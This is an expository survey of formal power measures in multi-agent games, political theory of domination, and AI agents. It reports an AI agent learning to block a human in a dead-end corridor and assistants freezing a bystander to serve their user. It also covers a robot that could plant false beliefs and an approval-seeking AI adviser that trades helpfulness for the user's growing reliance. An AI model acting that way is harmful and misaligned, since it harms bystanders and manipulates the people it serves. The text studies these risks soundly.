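The setting is a *Bayesian game*. Each player privately draws a type, which determines her goal, and then all the players act at once. A strategy says how a player acts for each type, possibly at random. If $\sigma$ lists everyone's strategies, the power of player $i$ is

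$$\mathrm{POWER}_i(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\left[\max_{a_i}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r_i(t_i,a_i,a_{-i}) \mid t_i\right]\right]$$

where $t_i$ is her type, $a_i$ is her action, $r_i$ is her reward and $a_{-i}$ stands for the other players' actions under their strategies in $\sigma$. For each goal, the formula finds her best action against what the others are doing, and then it averages over her goals. Her own strategy makes no difference to her POWER, because the formula replaces it with the best reply.

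The main theorem concerns *constant-sum* games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number $c$. In such a game,

$$\sum_i \mathrm{POWER}_i(\sigma) \ \ge\ c$$

and the two sides are equal exactly when $\sigma$ is a Nash equilibrium. The proof is short. A player's best reply earns at least as much as her present strategy, so her POWER is at least the reward she currently expects. Those expected rewards add up to $c$, so the total is higher than $c$ only if somebody isn't already playing a best reply.

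Suppose Ella gets 1 if she leaves, the guard gets 1 if she doesn't (so $c = 1$), and neither can see the other's choice.

| Ella's door | Guard's door | Ella's POWER | Guard's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Coin toss | Left 70% of the time | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Always right | Left 70% of the time | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Always left | Always left | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

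In the last row, Ella walks into the guard every time, but her POWER is 1 because she could take the other door. The guard's POWER is also 1 because he always stops her. Only one of them can win, so adding their POWER counts the same prize twice. Stavrianos's own example is a chess game between two beginners, either of whom could win easily by switching to perfect play.

Adding up several people's power scores is risky because each score is calculated with everyone else's behaviour held fixed. Ten people at a bus stop can each be scored as able to take the last seat, even though only one of them can have it.

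Stavrianos suggests that power becomes scarcer as players get better at taking their opportunities. The theorem doesn't show that every improvement has this effect, and the second and third rows are a counterexample. When Ella stops tossing a coin and always goes right, her chance of leaving rises from 0.5 to 0.7. But she also becomes predictable, so the guard's POWER doubles and the total rises from 1.2 to 1.7. To reduce the guard's POWER, she has to become harder to exploit, which may mean doing worse against the way he plays now.

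Stavrianos also suspects that when all players have identical rewards, their total POWER is as high as if each could choose everyone's actions. That can't be true for every set of strategies, because if the friendly guard and Ella both choose by coin toss, each has a POWER of only 0.5, although coordinating would give each of them 1.

Turner later added a warning to his own copy of Stavrianos that it is a mistake to think of reward functions as specifying a trained AI system's goals. The theorem still holds, because it applies to any numbers that represent how much the players value each outcome, but it is hard to know which numbers describe a real system.

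### A human and an AI agent in a maze

*Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) reports experiments from the company Gladstone AI that avoid choosing an equilibrium by training two agents in turn. First, the human agent learns the best policy for each of many random reward functions while the AI agent moves at random. The researchers then freeze the human's policies and train the AI agent to do as well as possible against them on its own random reward functions. An agent's POWER at a state is its average normalised value from that state when both agents follow these policies. The researchers freeze the human's policies because they assume a powerful AI system would learn so much faster than people that human behaviour would seem fixed to it.

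The two scores therefore measure different things. The AI agent's POWER is the value of its best reply, while the human's POWER is the value of a policy that was best before the AI agent was trained but may now be poor.

The human's score can also depend heavily on how the AI agent behaves before its training. Suppose Ella learns while an untrained guard picks doors at random. Neither door is better, so she picks at random too. The guard then learns to stop her, but succeeds only half the time. If the untrained guard had stood at the left door 51% of the time, she would have learned to always go right, and the trained guard would stop her every time.

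Harris and simonsdsuo's maze has 31 cells, so there are 961 combinations of positions if the agents can share a cell and 930 if they can't. The two agents' reward functions are statistically independent. The table gives the correlation between the human's POWER and the AI agent's POWER across all these combinations.

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents ($\gamma = 0.1$) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
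| Far-sighted agents ($\gamma = 0.99$) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, so states that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other, even though their goals are unrelated. In one comparison with short-sighted agents, the human's POWER was 0.680 when the AI agent was in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI agent was at a junction, where the AI agent had more options. When the agents couldn't share a cell, the human had less POWER with the AI agent in the corridor (0.640) than at the junction (0.651), because the AI agent in the corridor was in the human's way.

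The ban on sharing a cell gave short-sighted agents a common interest in staying apart, which made the correlation less negative. For far-sighted agents, the ban made it more negative. The AI agent had the most POWER when the human was in a dead-end corridor whose exit it could soon block. As the researchers varied the discount rate, signs of this blocking option appeared fairly suddenly somewhere above $\gamma = 0.9$.

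*Summary of the sequence*, an overview of these experiments, concludes that agents with unrelated goals tend to compete unless someone tries to align them. On a smaller, nine-cell grid, the same researchers found that the correlation between the agents' POWERs stayed negative until the correlation between their rewards reached about 0.2.

The two agents compete even though they can walk through each other, because each reward function assigns a separate random reward to every combination of their positions. Nearly every goal the human might have is therefore partly about where the AI agent is. If each agent cared only about its own cell, neither could affect the other's rewards, and both correlations in the first column of the table would be 0. The corridor is better evidence of a conflict over movement, because a blocked exit would also harm a human who cared only about her own position.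 But an AI agent that cared only about its own position would have less reason to block her there.

### Cautious beliefs and other people's goals

Heitzig and Potham's first version of goal-attainment power, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, combines several treatments of other agents. It models a person who estimates the value of an action $a$ for a goal $g$ as

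$$Q(s,g,a) = \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\mu}\left[\min_{a_r}\ \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[U_g(s') + \gamma V(s',g)\right]\right]$$

Here $a'$ stands for the other people's actions, and $\mu$ for her fixed beliefs about how they will act. $U_g(s')$ is 1 if the next state attains the goal and 0 otherwise, and $V$ is her estimate of her prospects from that state. The minimum runs over every action $a_r$ that the robot hasn't ruled out by a commitment, so she assumes the robot will take whichever of these is worst for her.

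These beliefs affect only how she acts. Her score depends on what would then happen under the robot's actual policy, with the other people's behaviour averaged over their possible goals.

Suppose a robot guards Ella's two doors and always stands at the left one, but hasn't committed to doing so. She thinks it might block whichever door she picks, so both doors look equally bad. She chooses at random and gets out half the time. If the robot commits to the left door, she knows the right door will work. With the softmax rule and $\beta = 3$, she picks it about 95% of the time. Her chance of leaving almost doubles, although the robot behaves as before.

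Heitzig and Potham assume that people are this cautious, without claiming that they really are, because the assumption gives a robot that maximises human power a reason to make promises and label its buttons. They also want to model human behaviour before choosing the robot's policy, which avoids the problem of multiple equilibria.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that when a measure separates beliefs from behaviour, a robot might increase people's measured power by giving them false beliefs about one another. Suppose a bridge needs two builders, but each of two neighbours will help only if she expects the other to stay at home. A robot could get the bridge built by telling each of them that the other is ill. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the robot for gaps between what people expect of others and what those others do.

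In the 2026 version, Heitzig and Potham leave the cautious calculation out of the measure. The people they model can adapt to the robot's visible past actions, because these affect the state, but don't play a best response to its policy, which they can't observe. One of the axioms for capability requires averaging other people's policies over all their possible goals.

This average can hide a lasting conflict. Suppose two neighbours share a car, and each has four possible goals for Saturday, only one of which requires the car. If both want it, they toss a coin. With equal weights on the goals, each neighbour's capability for the goal that needs the car is $3/4 + 1/4 \times 1/2$, or 0.875 before discounting. If one neighbour needs the car every Saturday, the other's capability for that goal is actually 0.5. The average is sensible for a robot that doesn't know what people want, but it overstates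 capability in this case.

The averaging also happens at every step, as if other people drew new goals each time. If Ella tries the right door twice, and the guard wants either traffic or shade with the same weights as before, the calculation gives her an 8/9 chance of getting through. If the guard's goal lasted all day, a guard who blocked her first try would also block her second, so her chance would be 2/3. After being blocked once, she would be certain to get through by trying the left door instead. To represent this, the modeller has to build the persistence of the guard's goal into the states.

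### What happens to bystanders

An assistant that helps one person can get in another's way. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measure this for a *bystander*, who shares a space with an AI assistant and the user it serves. They use effective empowerment, which Song and colleagues applied to language-model agents, in the form

$$E_n(s;\pi) = I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\ S_n \mid s)$$

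where $A_1,\dots,A_n$ are the bystander's next $n$ actions, $S_n$ is the state after the last of them and $\pi$ is the assistant's policy. The result depends on the policies of the user and the assistant as well as on how the bystander really acts.

If $J(\pi)$ is the expected discounted sum of the bystander's effective empowerment over an episode, her *disempowerment* is

$$D(\pi,\pi_0) = J(\pi_0) - J(\pi)$$

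where $\pi_0$ is a reference policy for the assistant. In the experiments, the reference assistant acts at random. Yang and colleagues prove that an assistant disempowers the bystander if it chooses harmful actions often enough for her losses to outweigh any gains elsewhere. This is close to restating the definition, so the experiments carry most of the weight.

The experiments take place on 5-by-5 grids with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal cell, earn a point for reaching it and then get a new goal. The assistant moves boxes. Yang and colleagues trained some assistants to maximise the user's effective empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither objective included the bystander's empowerment. For each kind of assistant, the table shows the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

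| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differ significantly only for the two most capable kinds of assistant. Assistants that inferred the user's goal often froze the bystander when she tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated her movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The other assistants may have had less reason to stop her because their objective already assumes, in calculating the user's empowerment, that she moves at random.

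The definition counts any positive loss of empowerment, so these percentages don't measure how much the bystanders lost. Assistants that were equally likely to help or harm them by accident would score about 50%, and only the 96% figure is far above that.

The result also depends on the reference policy the trained assistant is compared with. In one layout, a bystander starts in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant leaves the box there because moving it wouldn't help the user. A random assistant would sometimes move the box by accident, so the trained assistant counts as disempowering the bystander, even though she loses nothing compared with having no assistant.

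The user and the bystander both follow a standard path-finding method and never learn to respond differently. A real bystander might find another route, ask the assistant to move, complain to the user or give up on goals that the assistant keeps blocking. Yang and colleagues keep people's behaviour fixed to isolate the effect of training the assistant, and they suggest adaptive bystanders for future work.

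Predictable walking is also a problem for the measure, because someone who always does the same thing in the same state has an effective empowerment of 0, whatever the assistant does. Yang and colleagues' estimator avoids this by trying each possible first action equally often. But the other agents also act at random during that step, and everyone acts at random for the rest of the three-step horizon.

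The assistant's real policy therefore affects which states the bystander reaches, but not the estimate at each state. Suppose Ella's doors lead to different streets, she is equally likely to pick either, and the guard always blocks the door she picks. Her effective empowerment over one step is 0 bits, because she stays in the hall whatever she does. An estimate that assumed the guard moved at random would be 0.5 bits.

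Yang and colleagues also trained assistants to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested these assistants on 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Bystanders earned more reward and users earned less. Yang and colleagues chose to weight the two equally, and they say there is no correct answer about whom to prioritise.

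### Other agents as noise

Ordinary empowerment raises a further question in a group, because it has a maximum over each agent's actions. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, treat each agent's actions as a signal to its own future state and everyone else's actions as noise. They approximate the effects of actions as linear and limit the total strength of each agent's signal. With one dimension to control, an agent's empowerment is

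$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{P}{N+Q}\right)$$

where $P$ is the strength of its own influence, $N$ is the noise in its sensor and $Q$ is the strength of the other agents' influence. Suppose a man in a canoe has $P = 3$ and $N = 1$. Alone, he has 1 bit of empowerment. If a companion can also rock the canoe with $Q = 2$, he has half a bit.

Each agent can spread its influence over several dimensions, and the best spread depends on where the others create noise. Shah and colleagues update one agent's distribution at a time until none of the distributions change, which gives a Nash equilibrium.

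As with a single agent, these distributions are for scoring states and don't predict behaviour. The companion lowers the man's score even if she sits still, because she *could* rock the canoe. The calculation also treats her movements as unpredictable. If he knew in advance how she would move, he could allow for it and recover the full bit. When Shah and colleagues' agents choose what to do next, they assume instead that all the others do nothing.

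An agent can maximise either its own empowerment or another agent's. In simulations of two agents joined by a tendon, self-interested agents formed a dominance hierarchy if one was stronger and cooperated if their strengths were similar. In a simulated flock of 125, self-interested agents split into two bands that moved in opposite directions, whereas such flocks usually settle on a shared heading.

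### A teammate's worst move

In a cooperative team, the modeller may know how the others intend to behave and still want to know how much damage they could do. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, measure one agent's power over another by combining a fixed policy with a worst case. The power of agent $j$ over agent $i$ is

$$U_i(\pi) - \min_{a_j} U_i(a_j,\pi)$$

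where $U_i(\pi)$ is the total reward that $i$ expects if everyone follows the policies in $\pi$, and $U_i(a_j,\pi)$ is what $i$ expects if $j$ takes action $a_j$ now and then returns to its policy.

In one example, two players each choose whether to trust, defend or attack. Trusting earns 3, or 0 if the other player attacks. Defending always earns 2, and attacking earns 0. If both trust, each has a power of 3 over the other. A player who defends reduces the other's power over them to 0.

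Li and Dennis subtract this power, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, from an agent's reward. Trusting is then worth $3 - 3\lambda$ and defending is worth 2, so an agent should defend if $\lambda$ is above 1/3. In this one-step game, $\lambda$ is also the probability that the other player attacks, since trusting a player who attacks with probability $\lambda$ earns $3 - 3\lambda$ on average. Li and Dennis prove that for any $\lambda$, there is a set of policies in which every player makes this trade-off optimally.

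The penalty has to apply in every state, including those reached only after an agent has misbehaved. Otherwise, agents that had avoided forming a fragile assembly line would form one as soon as another agent failed, because the model allows only one failure. In a cooperative kitchen game modelled on *Overcooked*, two training methods based on this idea reduced power compared with training on reward alone.

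The measure is less suitable outside cooperative teams. If a player already attacks every time, he can do no worse, so his power over a trusting player is 0, and he scores lower than a kind colleague who could do the same harm. Li and Dennis discuss a related case, in which every action available to one player makes the other lose 10. They count this as no power because the loss is inevitable. They designed the measure to show what a team loses when a member departs from the plan, and it does that well.

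### Looking for a neutral assumption

Random behaviour is not a neutral assumption, because it depends on how the modeller lists the actions, as the random-choice baseline does. If the guard can also sit on a bench and chooses among the three places at random, Ella's chance rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

Assuming that other people will do their worst requires no claim about what they want, but it treats them all as enemies. Hardly anyone could cross a busy road if the drivers were trying to stop them, and many everyday abilities would therefore score 0. Putting other people's present behaviour into the transition function assumes that they will keep behaving that way whatever the agent tries, though this assumption can look like a plain description of the world.

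The choice can reverse a comparison between two situations. Suppose the next hall has one unguarded door, whose lock jams 40% of the time. Ella gets one try in either hall.

| Treatment of the guard | Question about Ella | Guarded hall | Unguarded hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy, always at the left door | What can she do if he keeps to his present rule? | 1 | 0.6 |
| Equilibrium with a hostile guard | What can she do once both have adjusted to each other? | 0.5 | 0.6 |
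| Average over his goals | What can she do if she doesn't know what he wants? | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| Worst case, if he sees her choice | What can she do whatever he does? | 0 | 0.6 |

Two people can agree about what Ella and the guard can do and how the doors work, and still rank the halls differently. Someone who has watched this guard for a month and wants to get Ella out tonight should choose the guarded hall. An architect who doesn't know who will be on duty in ten years could reasonably prefer the other one.

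## Power that depends on other people's compliance

Ella only needed the guard to stay out of her way, but many powerful people need others to act for them. Fiona commands one soldier and can give him four orders: advance, retreat, dig in or stand guard. If he always obeys, she can choose among four outcomes, so her empowerment, the channel capacity from her orders to his acts, is 2 bits.

Suppose instead that he obeys 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the four acts at random. A random act matches the order a quarter of the time, so he does what she ordered 92.5% of the time. Her empowerment is then

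$$2 - \left(0.925\log_2\frac{1}{0.925} + 3\times 0.025\log_2\frac{1}{0.025}\right) \approx 1.50 \text{ bits}$$

Her empowerment also depends on what he does in the other 10% of cases. If he goes home, it is 1.80 bits, because his failures never look like obedience to a different order. If he chooses his wrong acts to reduce her influence as much as possible, it is 1.37 bits.

The table compares five soldiers. The last two columns give Fiona's chance of getting the act she wants, first if she orders that act and then if she gives whichever order is most likely to produce it.

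| What the soldier does | Empowerment (bits) | Ordering what she wants | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Obeys 90% of the time, otherwise acts at random | 1.50 | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Carries out the next order on the list | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| Picks at random among the three acts she didn't order | 0.42 | 0% | 33% |
| Goes home whatever she orders | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The soldier in the third row digs in when Fiona says "retreat" and advances when she says "stand guard". Her orders still determine exactly what he does, so her empowerment is still 2 bits. But if she hasn't noticed the pattern, she never gets what she wants. As with the code to Clara's safe, empowerment and attainable-utility power count what she could achieve with a policy she doesn't know. Goal-attainment power can assign her a capability of 0 for every act.

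Her empowerment falls to 0 only if the soldier's behavior doesn't depend on her orders. If he never does what she orders, but has to do one of the other three things, she still has at least $\log_2(4/3)$ bits, or about 0.42, because each order rules out one act.

### Machines and mutineers

Of the four treatments of Ella's guard, the fixed policy and the worst case go wrong in opposite directions when applied to Fiona's soldier.

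If the modeller writes the soldier's obedience into the transition function, Fiona's four orders work like four buttons on a machine. In the model, he then obeys even orders that nobody has tested. Over five orders, Fiona has 1,024 possible sequences and, if the outcome records everything he does, 10 bits of empowerment. Some of those sequences send him back and forth across the same field all day. A real soldier might refuse to do that, and he might also stop obeying if his pay stopped. A fixed transition function leaves out these possibilities, so it overstates what Fiona can do.

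Fiona scores 0 in the worst case, because the soldier could go home whatever she ordered. A passer-by who shouts the same four orders over the fence also scores 0, even though Fiona's rank is meant to make the soldier more likely to obey her. Offices, contracts and leadership all work by making people more likely to comply with one person than with another, and a measure that assumes total defiance leaves out this difference.

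A modeller could instead assume a minimum rate of obedience. If the soldier carries out each order at least 90% of the time and otherwise does whatever limits Fiona's power most, she is guaranteed 1.37 bits. The passer-by has no such minimum, so the value in that case stays at 0. Someone still has to justify the 90%, and records of obedience in a quiet garrison are weak evidence of how a soldier will behave in a retreat under fire.

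### Obedience that depends on the purpose

Soldiers also care about the reason for an order. Fiona might want her soldier to advance so that she can relieve a besieged town or seize the parliament building, and he may obey only in the first case. The same difficulty arose with Ann's porter, who would let her out to see a doctor but not to go to a party. Here the difficulty can change which of two people has more power.

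Suppose Fiona's soldier is a militiaman who obeys every order that serves the town's defence and 10% of the orders that serve a coup. Greta's is a mercenary who obeys 70% of her orders, whatever their purpose. A soldier who disobeys goes home. The table gives each commander's chance of getting an order carried out.

| | Defence | Coup | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiona (militiaman) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
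| Greta (mercenary) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Fiona ranks first only if defensive goals carry more than two-thirds of the weight. But a modeller who has watched only defensive operations, and assumes obedience is the same for every goal, will give her 1 for both purposes and rank her first whatever the weights.

The standard measures assume a transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$, but modelling the militiaman requires $P(s' \mid s,a,g)$, where $g$ is the goal of his commander, Fiona. Empowerment doesn't take a goal as an input, so Fiona gets two scores, 2 bits when she means to defend the town and 0.2 bits when she plans a coup. Turner and colleagues' permutation argument also fails, because swapping the rewards for defence and for a coup changes what the militiaman will do.

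One repair is to make a statement of Fiona's purpose part of her action. But if the soldier believes whatever she says, her best policy for a coup is to lie, and she again scores 1 for every goal. If he judges her purpose from other evidence, the modeller can include that evidence in the states. If he knows her purpose because he knows her well, the only accurate model has a separate transition function for each goal. For a country that wants its army to be able to defend it but not overthrow it, separate scores for defence and for a coup are more useful than their average anyway.

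### Power with others and power despite them

Political theorists disagree about whether Fiona's 2 bits, which she owes entirely to a cooperative soldier, should count as power. In one tradition, power has to overcome resistance. Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1640 that power is simply the excess of one person's power over another's, since equal powers cancel out. The sociologist Max Weber also tied power to overcoming resistance. Hannah Arendt, by contrast, emphasised what people can do when they act together.

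Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, argues that an agent's social power within a given social structure is her capacity to bring about outcomes *with* the assistance of some people and *despite* the resistance of others, where either group may be empty. He thinks theorists who reduce all social power to power over others have confused power over others with power despite resistance. Assistance doesn't require a shared plan, because he also counts strategic and non-strategic coordination as ways of having power with others.

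Under this definition, Fiona scores 2 if her soldier is counted among those who assist her and 0 if he is counted among those who resist. A complete statement of her power must therefore specify which group he belongs to. Abizadeh's approach seems better than a blanket requirement to overcome resistance, under which an orchestra conductor would have no power because the violinists could put down their bows.

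The requirement that power prevail over resistance is still partly right. Menge (2018), in *The role of power in social explanation*, points out that we wouldn't say a boss has power if her employees work late only when they feel generous. But he also shows that being able to overcome resistance isn't enough for stable power. In his example, Boss can make unwilling employees work overtime because they fear she will fire them. Her threat works only because the personnel department, the IT department and security all carry out her decisions, which they do because they adore her and can't bear to see her sad. If she became less lovable, she would lose her ability to overcome anyone's resistance. Most power to overcome one person's resistance therefore depends on power with other people.

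Menge uses this to doubt that social power is a stable capacity, one that would have its characteristic effects in many different social settings. He examines three possible foundations for such a capacity:

- *Force.* A robber with a gun can get a wallet. If she makes her victim sign over his house, the signature gives her the house only if the rest of society treats it as valid.
- *Resources.* What a state needs to deter a nuclear attack differs from what it needs to change another country's trade policy. Even access to a resource depends on other people standing back and letting its owner use it.
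- *Acceptance.* The workers in a cooperative may agree to let Boss assign the daily work, and then follow an assignment because she gave it, even if they see no other reason for it. But they will keep to this agreement only while they care about the company, or lack better jobs elsewhere.

The last example is the closest real authority comes to a fixed transition function, because the workers respond to the order and not to its merits. But their reasons for accepting the arrangement can disappear. Menge also draws on Thomas Wartenberg's view that people have to keep reproducing the social alignment behind a person's power. For example, employees need regular pay, and Boss has to consider how they will react to her orders.

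Menge grants that his argument isn't decisive, and that theories of power may still work within one kind of society. A score like Fiona's 2 bits is still valid under his argument, because the formal measures score a state together with everything around it. But the argument undermines applying that score to new surroundings, such as assuming that Fiona would have 2 bits in any regiment. Her soldier might have wanted to do everything she ordered, which would make his perfect record of obedience partly systematic luck.

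### Ten subjects

When power depends on many people, their average willingness to comply isn't enough to determine how secure it is. Suppose a regime survives as long as at least six of its ten subjects comply, and each subject defects with probability 0.2. If they defect independently, the regime survives with probability

$$\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{10}{k}\,0.2^k\,0.8^{10-k} \approx 0.967$$

If a lost war or a famine would turn all ten subjects against the regime at once, and the chance of this is 0.2, the regime survives with probability 0.8. It is about six times as likely to fall as it was when the subjects decided independently, although each subject is as loyal as before. A modeller with a separate record for each subject can't tell these two regimes apart. One who draws each subject's goal separately has assumed independence, perhaps without noticing.

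Correlation can also help a regime. If each subject defects with probability 0.6, the regime survives 17% of the time when subjects act independently and 40% of the time when they all move together. The regime does better with independent subjects until the chance of defection passes about 42%.

An individual subject's power over the regime also depends on whether the others act together. If the other nine defect independently, each with probability 0.2, exactly four of them defect about 6.6% of the time, and in those cases her choice decides whether the regime survives. If the other nine always move together, her choice never decides it. Measuring each subject's power with everyone else's choices held fixed therefore assigns no power to subjects who all act together, even though they are the most dangerous to the regime.

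Subjects may also act alike because they watch one another. If defecting alone means prison, ten people who all want the regime gone may all comply because each expects the others to. One dispute about freedom centres on whether those ten have the power to bring down the regime.

### The people and the mob

The dispute concerns the *republican* idea of freedom. Pettit's *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* traces this idea from the Roman republic to the English, American and French revolutions. On this view, you are unfree if someone has the power to interfere with your choices as they please, even if they never use it. Republicans call this *domination*. Their standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do whatever he wants.

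In another of Pettit's examples, a doorkeeper can shut a door whenever he likes. Anyone who walks through does so only with his permission, however unlikely he is to shut it. By this standard, Ben's freedom to leave his room would depend on whether anyone could lock him in. Pettit originally objected to interference that is *arbitrary*, and later to interference that the person affected doesn't *control*. If you give a friend the key to your drinks cabinet and tell her to return it only at a day's notice, she isn't dominating you when she makes you wait, because you set that rule.

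With this choice of cases, the measure has to vary what other people want, without giving less weight to unlikely wants, but it can hold fixed the laws and other checks that would stop people from acting on those wants. A slave therefore has the same measured power under a kind master as under a cruel one.

Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that no society could meet this standard. Only a powerful state can protect people from one another, and only the people can keep the state in check, through protest and, as a last resort, revolution. No citizen can carry out a revolution alone, so the people must have this power jointly, because they could coordinate. But if being able to coordinate is enough to give a group power, almost any group of your neighbours has the power to attack you.

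Simpson's argument uses the example of a slave with three masters. Any two of the masters could restrain the slave by acting together, but all three are kind and don't want to. The philosopher Niko Kolodny had suggested, without endorsing it, a test that varies one person's will and holds everyone else's fixed. By that test, no master dominates the slave. If one master turns hostile, the test gives the odd result that the two kind masters now dominate the slave and the hostile one doesn't, because either kind master could restrain the slave by joining the hostile one, who can't do it alone. Simpson accepts this result but adds a second test that varies the wills of the whole group at once, including their willingness to coordinate. By that test, the three kind masters together dominate the slave.

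He defends the second test with examples about slaves and about a drowning swimmer. If people on a beach can form a human chain to reach the swimmer, they already have the power to save him, even before they join hands, although none of them could do it alone.

Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, reply that a group has an ability only if its members *would* act together when each cared enough about the result. Suppose two villagers can stop a third from using the well, but only if both act. Each loses 1 by acting and gains 5 if they succeed.

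| | Other acts | Other stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | 4 | −1 |
| Stays at home | 0 | 0 |

It is an equilibrium for both villagers to act, and also for both to stay at home. A villager should act if she thinks there is more than a 1 in 5 chance that the other will. If each is sure the other will stay at home, neither will act, however strongly they feel about the well. Ingham and Lovett say that such a pair lacks the ability to interfere. They call a group a *team* if it has overcome this problem and a *mere multitude* if it hasn't.

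The three tests disagree about what to vary and what to hold fixed. The table applies them to the three kind masters.

| Test | What varies | What stays fixed | Do the masters have the power to interfere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolodny's | One master's will | Everyone else's will | No |
| Simpson's | All the masters' wills, including whether they coordinate | Outsiders' wills | Yes |
| Ingham and Lovett's | How much each master cares | What each expects the others to do | Only if they would expect one another to join in |

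Simpson applies his argument to a Dalit, a member of the lowest group in the Indian caste system, who takes water from a well that higher castes also use. The other villagers have all come to reject caste, and only their convictions keep them from attacking him. Simpson thinks republicans must call the Dalit dominated. Ingham and Lovett answer that whether he is dominated depends on what the villagers believe about one another. If everyone thinks everyone else rejects caste, a villager who changed his mind would expect to act alone, so he wouldn't act, and the Dalit is not dominated. If people in the area are known to enforce caste rules, the villagers could still combine against the Dalit, and he is dominated even if these villagers wish him well.

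This reply works for strangers in a restaurant, who would not know how to organise a blockade of the door, but it is less convincing for the example of the well. The pair's inability depends on each being confident that the other will stay at home. If success were worth 500 to each of them, a 1 in 500 chance of help would be enough to make acting worthwhile. A rumour could make them act as a team without changing anybody's values, just as bad news could make ten independent subjects act as a bloc.

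Ingham and Lovett also limit which preferences count. A person's possible preferences are *ignorable* if nobody would behave differently if it became common knowledge that he doesn't have them. Common knowledge means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A flatmate's possible willingness to spend years in prison to keep you indoors is ignorable, because everyone already acts as if he isn't willing. If a husband has the legal power to forbid his wife to work, his possible wish to use it isn't ignorable, even if she is certain that he never would. Employers who don't know that he wouldn't may not try to recruit her, so she has less reason to train. The rule avoids probabilities, but it makes a person's freedom depend partly on what people around her take seriously, so a real danger that nobody has thought of seems to count as ignorable.

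Ingham and Lovett's positive account of the people's power also relies on expectations. Citizens can control officials when elections and a shared political culture lead each citizen to expect that enough others will resist abuses. Subjects of the old European monarchies could in principle have revolted at any time, but they usually had no way to coordinate, so Ingham and Lovett class them as multitudes. The ten subjects who all want the regime gone have the power to remove it only if they expect one another to act.

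Simpson's position is closer to Ingham and Lovett's than their titles suggest. Simpson concludes that people can be free only by relying on their fellow citizens' virtue, and he thinks Pettit's theory rules out such reliance. On Ingham and Lovett's account, freedom also depends on citizens who care enough about the rule of law to defend it. They accept that real teams can dominate, and mention consumers who might boycott shops that had voluntarily desegregated. A boycott of a company is less of a worry in itself, since Pettit agrees with Kolodny in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) that domination matters only insofar as its victims are individual people.

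### An adviser whose influence grows

Fiona's soldier obeys at a fixed rate. Oberman models an AI adviser whose messages can change how often a person follows them. The adviser can't act on the world directly. In each round, the person follows its advice with probability $\varepsilon_t$ and otherwise does what she had already planned, so the next state has the distribution

$$x_{t+1} \sim (1-\varepsilon_t)\,T(\cdot \mid x_t,a_t) + \varepsilon_t\,D(\cdot \mid x_t,m_t)$$

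where $T$ describes what follows from her own action $a_t$, and $D$ describes what follows if she complies with the message $m_t$. The rate $\varepsilon_t$ is also the adviser's power over a single step. If the advice differs from what she would usually do, the adviser can change the probability of some event by $\varepsilon_t$, and never by more. An adviser she always ignores has no power, and one she always obeys might as well be acting for her.

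Her reliance on the adviser grows and fades according to

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

where $\delta$ is the rate at which unused reliance fades and $\eta$ is how strongly the latest message builds it. With $\eta = 0.1$ in every round and no fading, reliance rises from 0 to 0.10, 0.19 and 0.271, and eventually approaches 1. If $\delta = 0.05$, it levels off at $\eta/(\eta+\delta)$, or two-thirds.

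The person's power is the value she can guarantee, whatever the adviser says:

$$W_u(x,\varepsilon) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{\sigma}\ V_u^{\pi,\sigma}(x,\varepsilon)$$

Here $u$ is her goal, $\pi$ is her own policy and $\sigma$ is the adviser's. The calculation holds her reliance fixed at its current level. In Oberman's smallest example, she chooses in each round between a hard task worth 1 to her and an easy one worth 0. Without an adviser, she always does the hard task. The worst adviser always recommends the easy one, so she can guarantee only $1-\varepsilon$ per round.

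Oberman proves that relying more on an adviser never increases what a person can guarantee, whatever her goal. An adviser with more influence can imitate one with less by using the extra influence to recommend what she was going to do anyway. This assumes that the adviser can recommend anything she might do. If it could recommend only the easy task but wanted her to do the hard one, her obedience would hinder it.

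He also shows that if each round is worth between 0 and 1, she loses at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ of her guaranteed value. The bound is loose. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and 5% reliance, it allows a loss of 5 out of a possible 10, but in the two-task example she loses only 0.5.

Whether an adviser will try to build reliance depends on its reward. Suppose the reward is the person's approval, and a message that builds reliance earns $c$ less approval than the most helpful answer. People who rely on the adviser also approve of it more, by $\alpha$ for each unit of reliance. Building reliance is then an investment, and it pays only if the adviser's discount rate satisfies

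$$\gamma > \frac{c}{\alpha\eta + c(1-\delta)}$$

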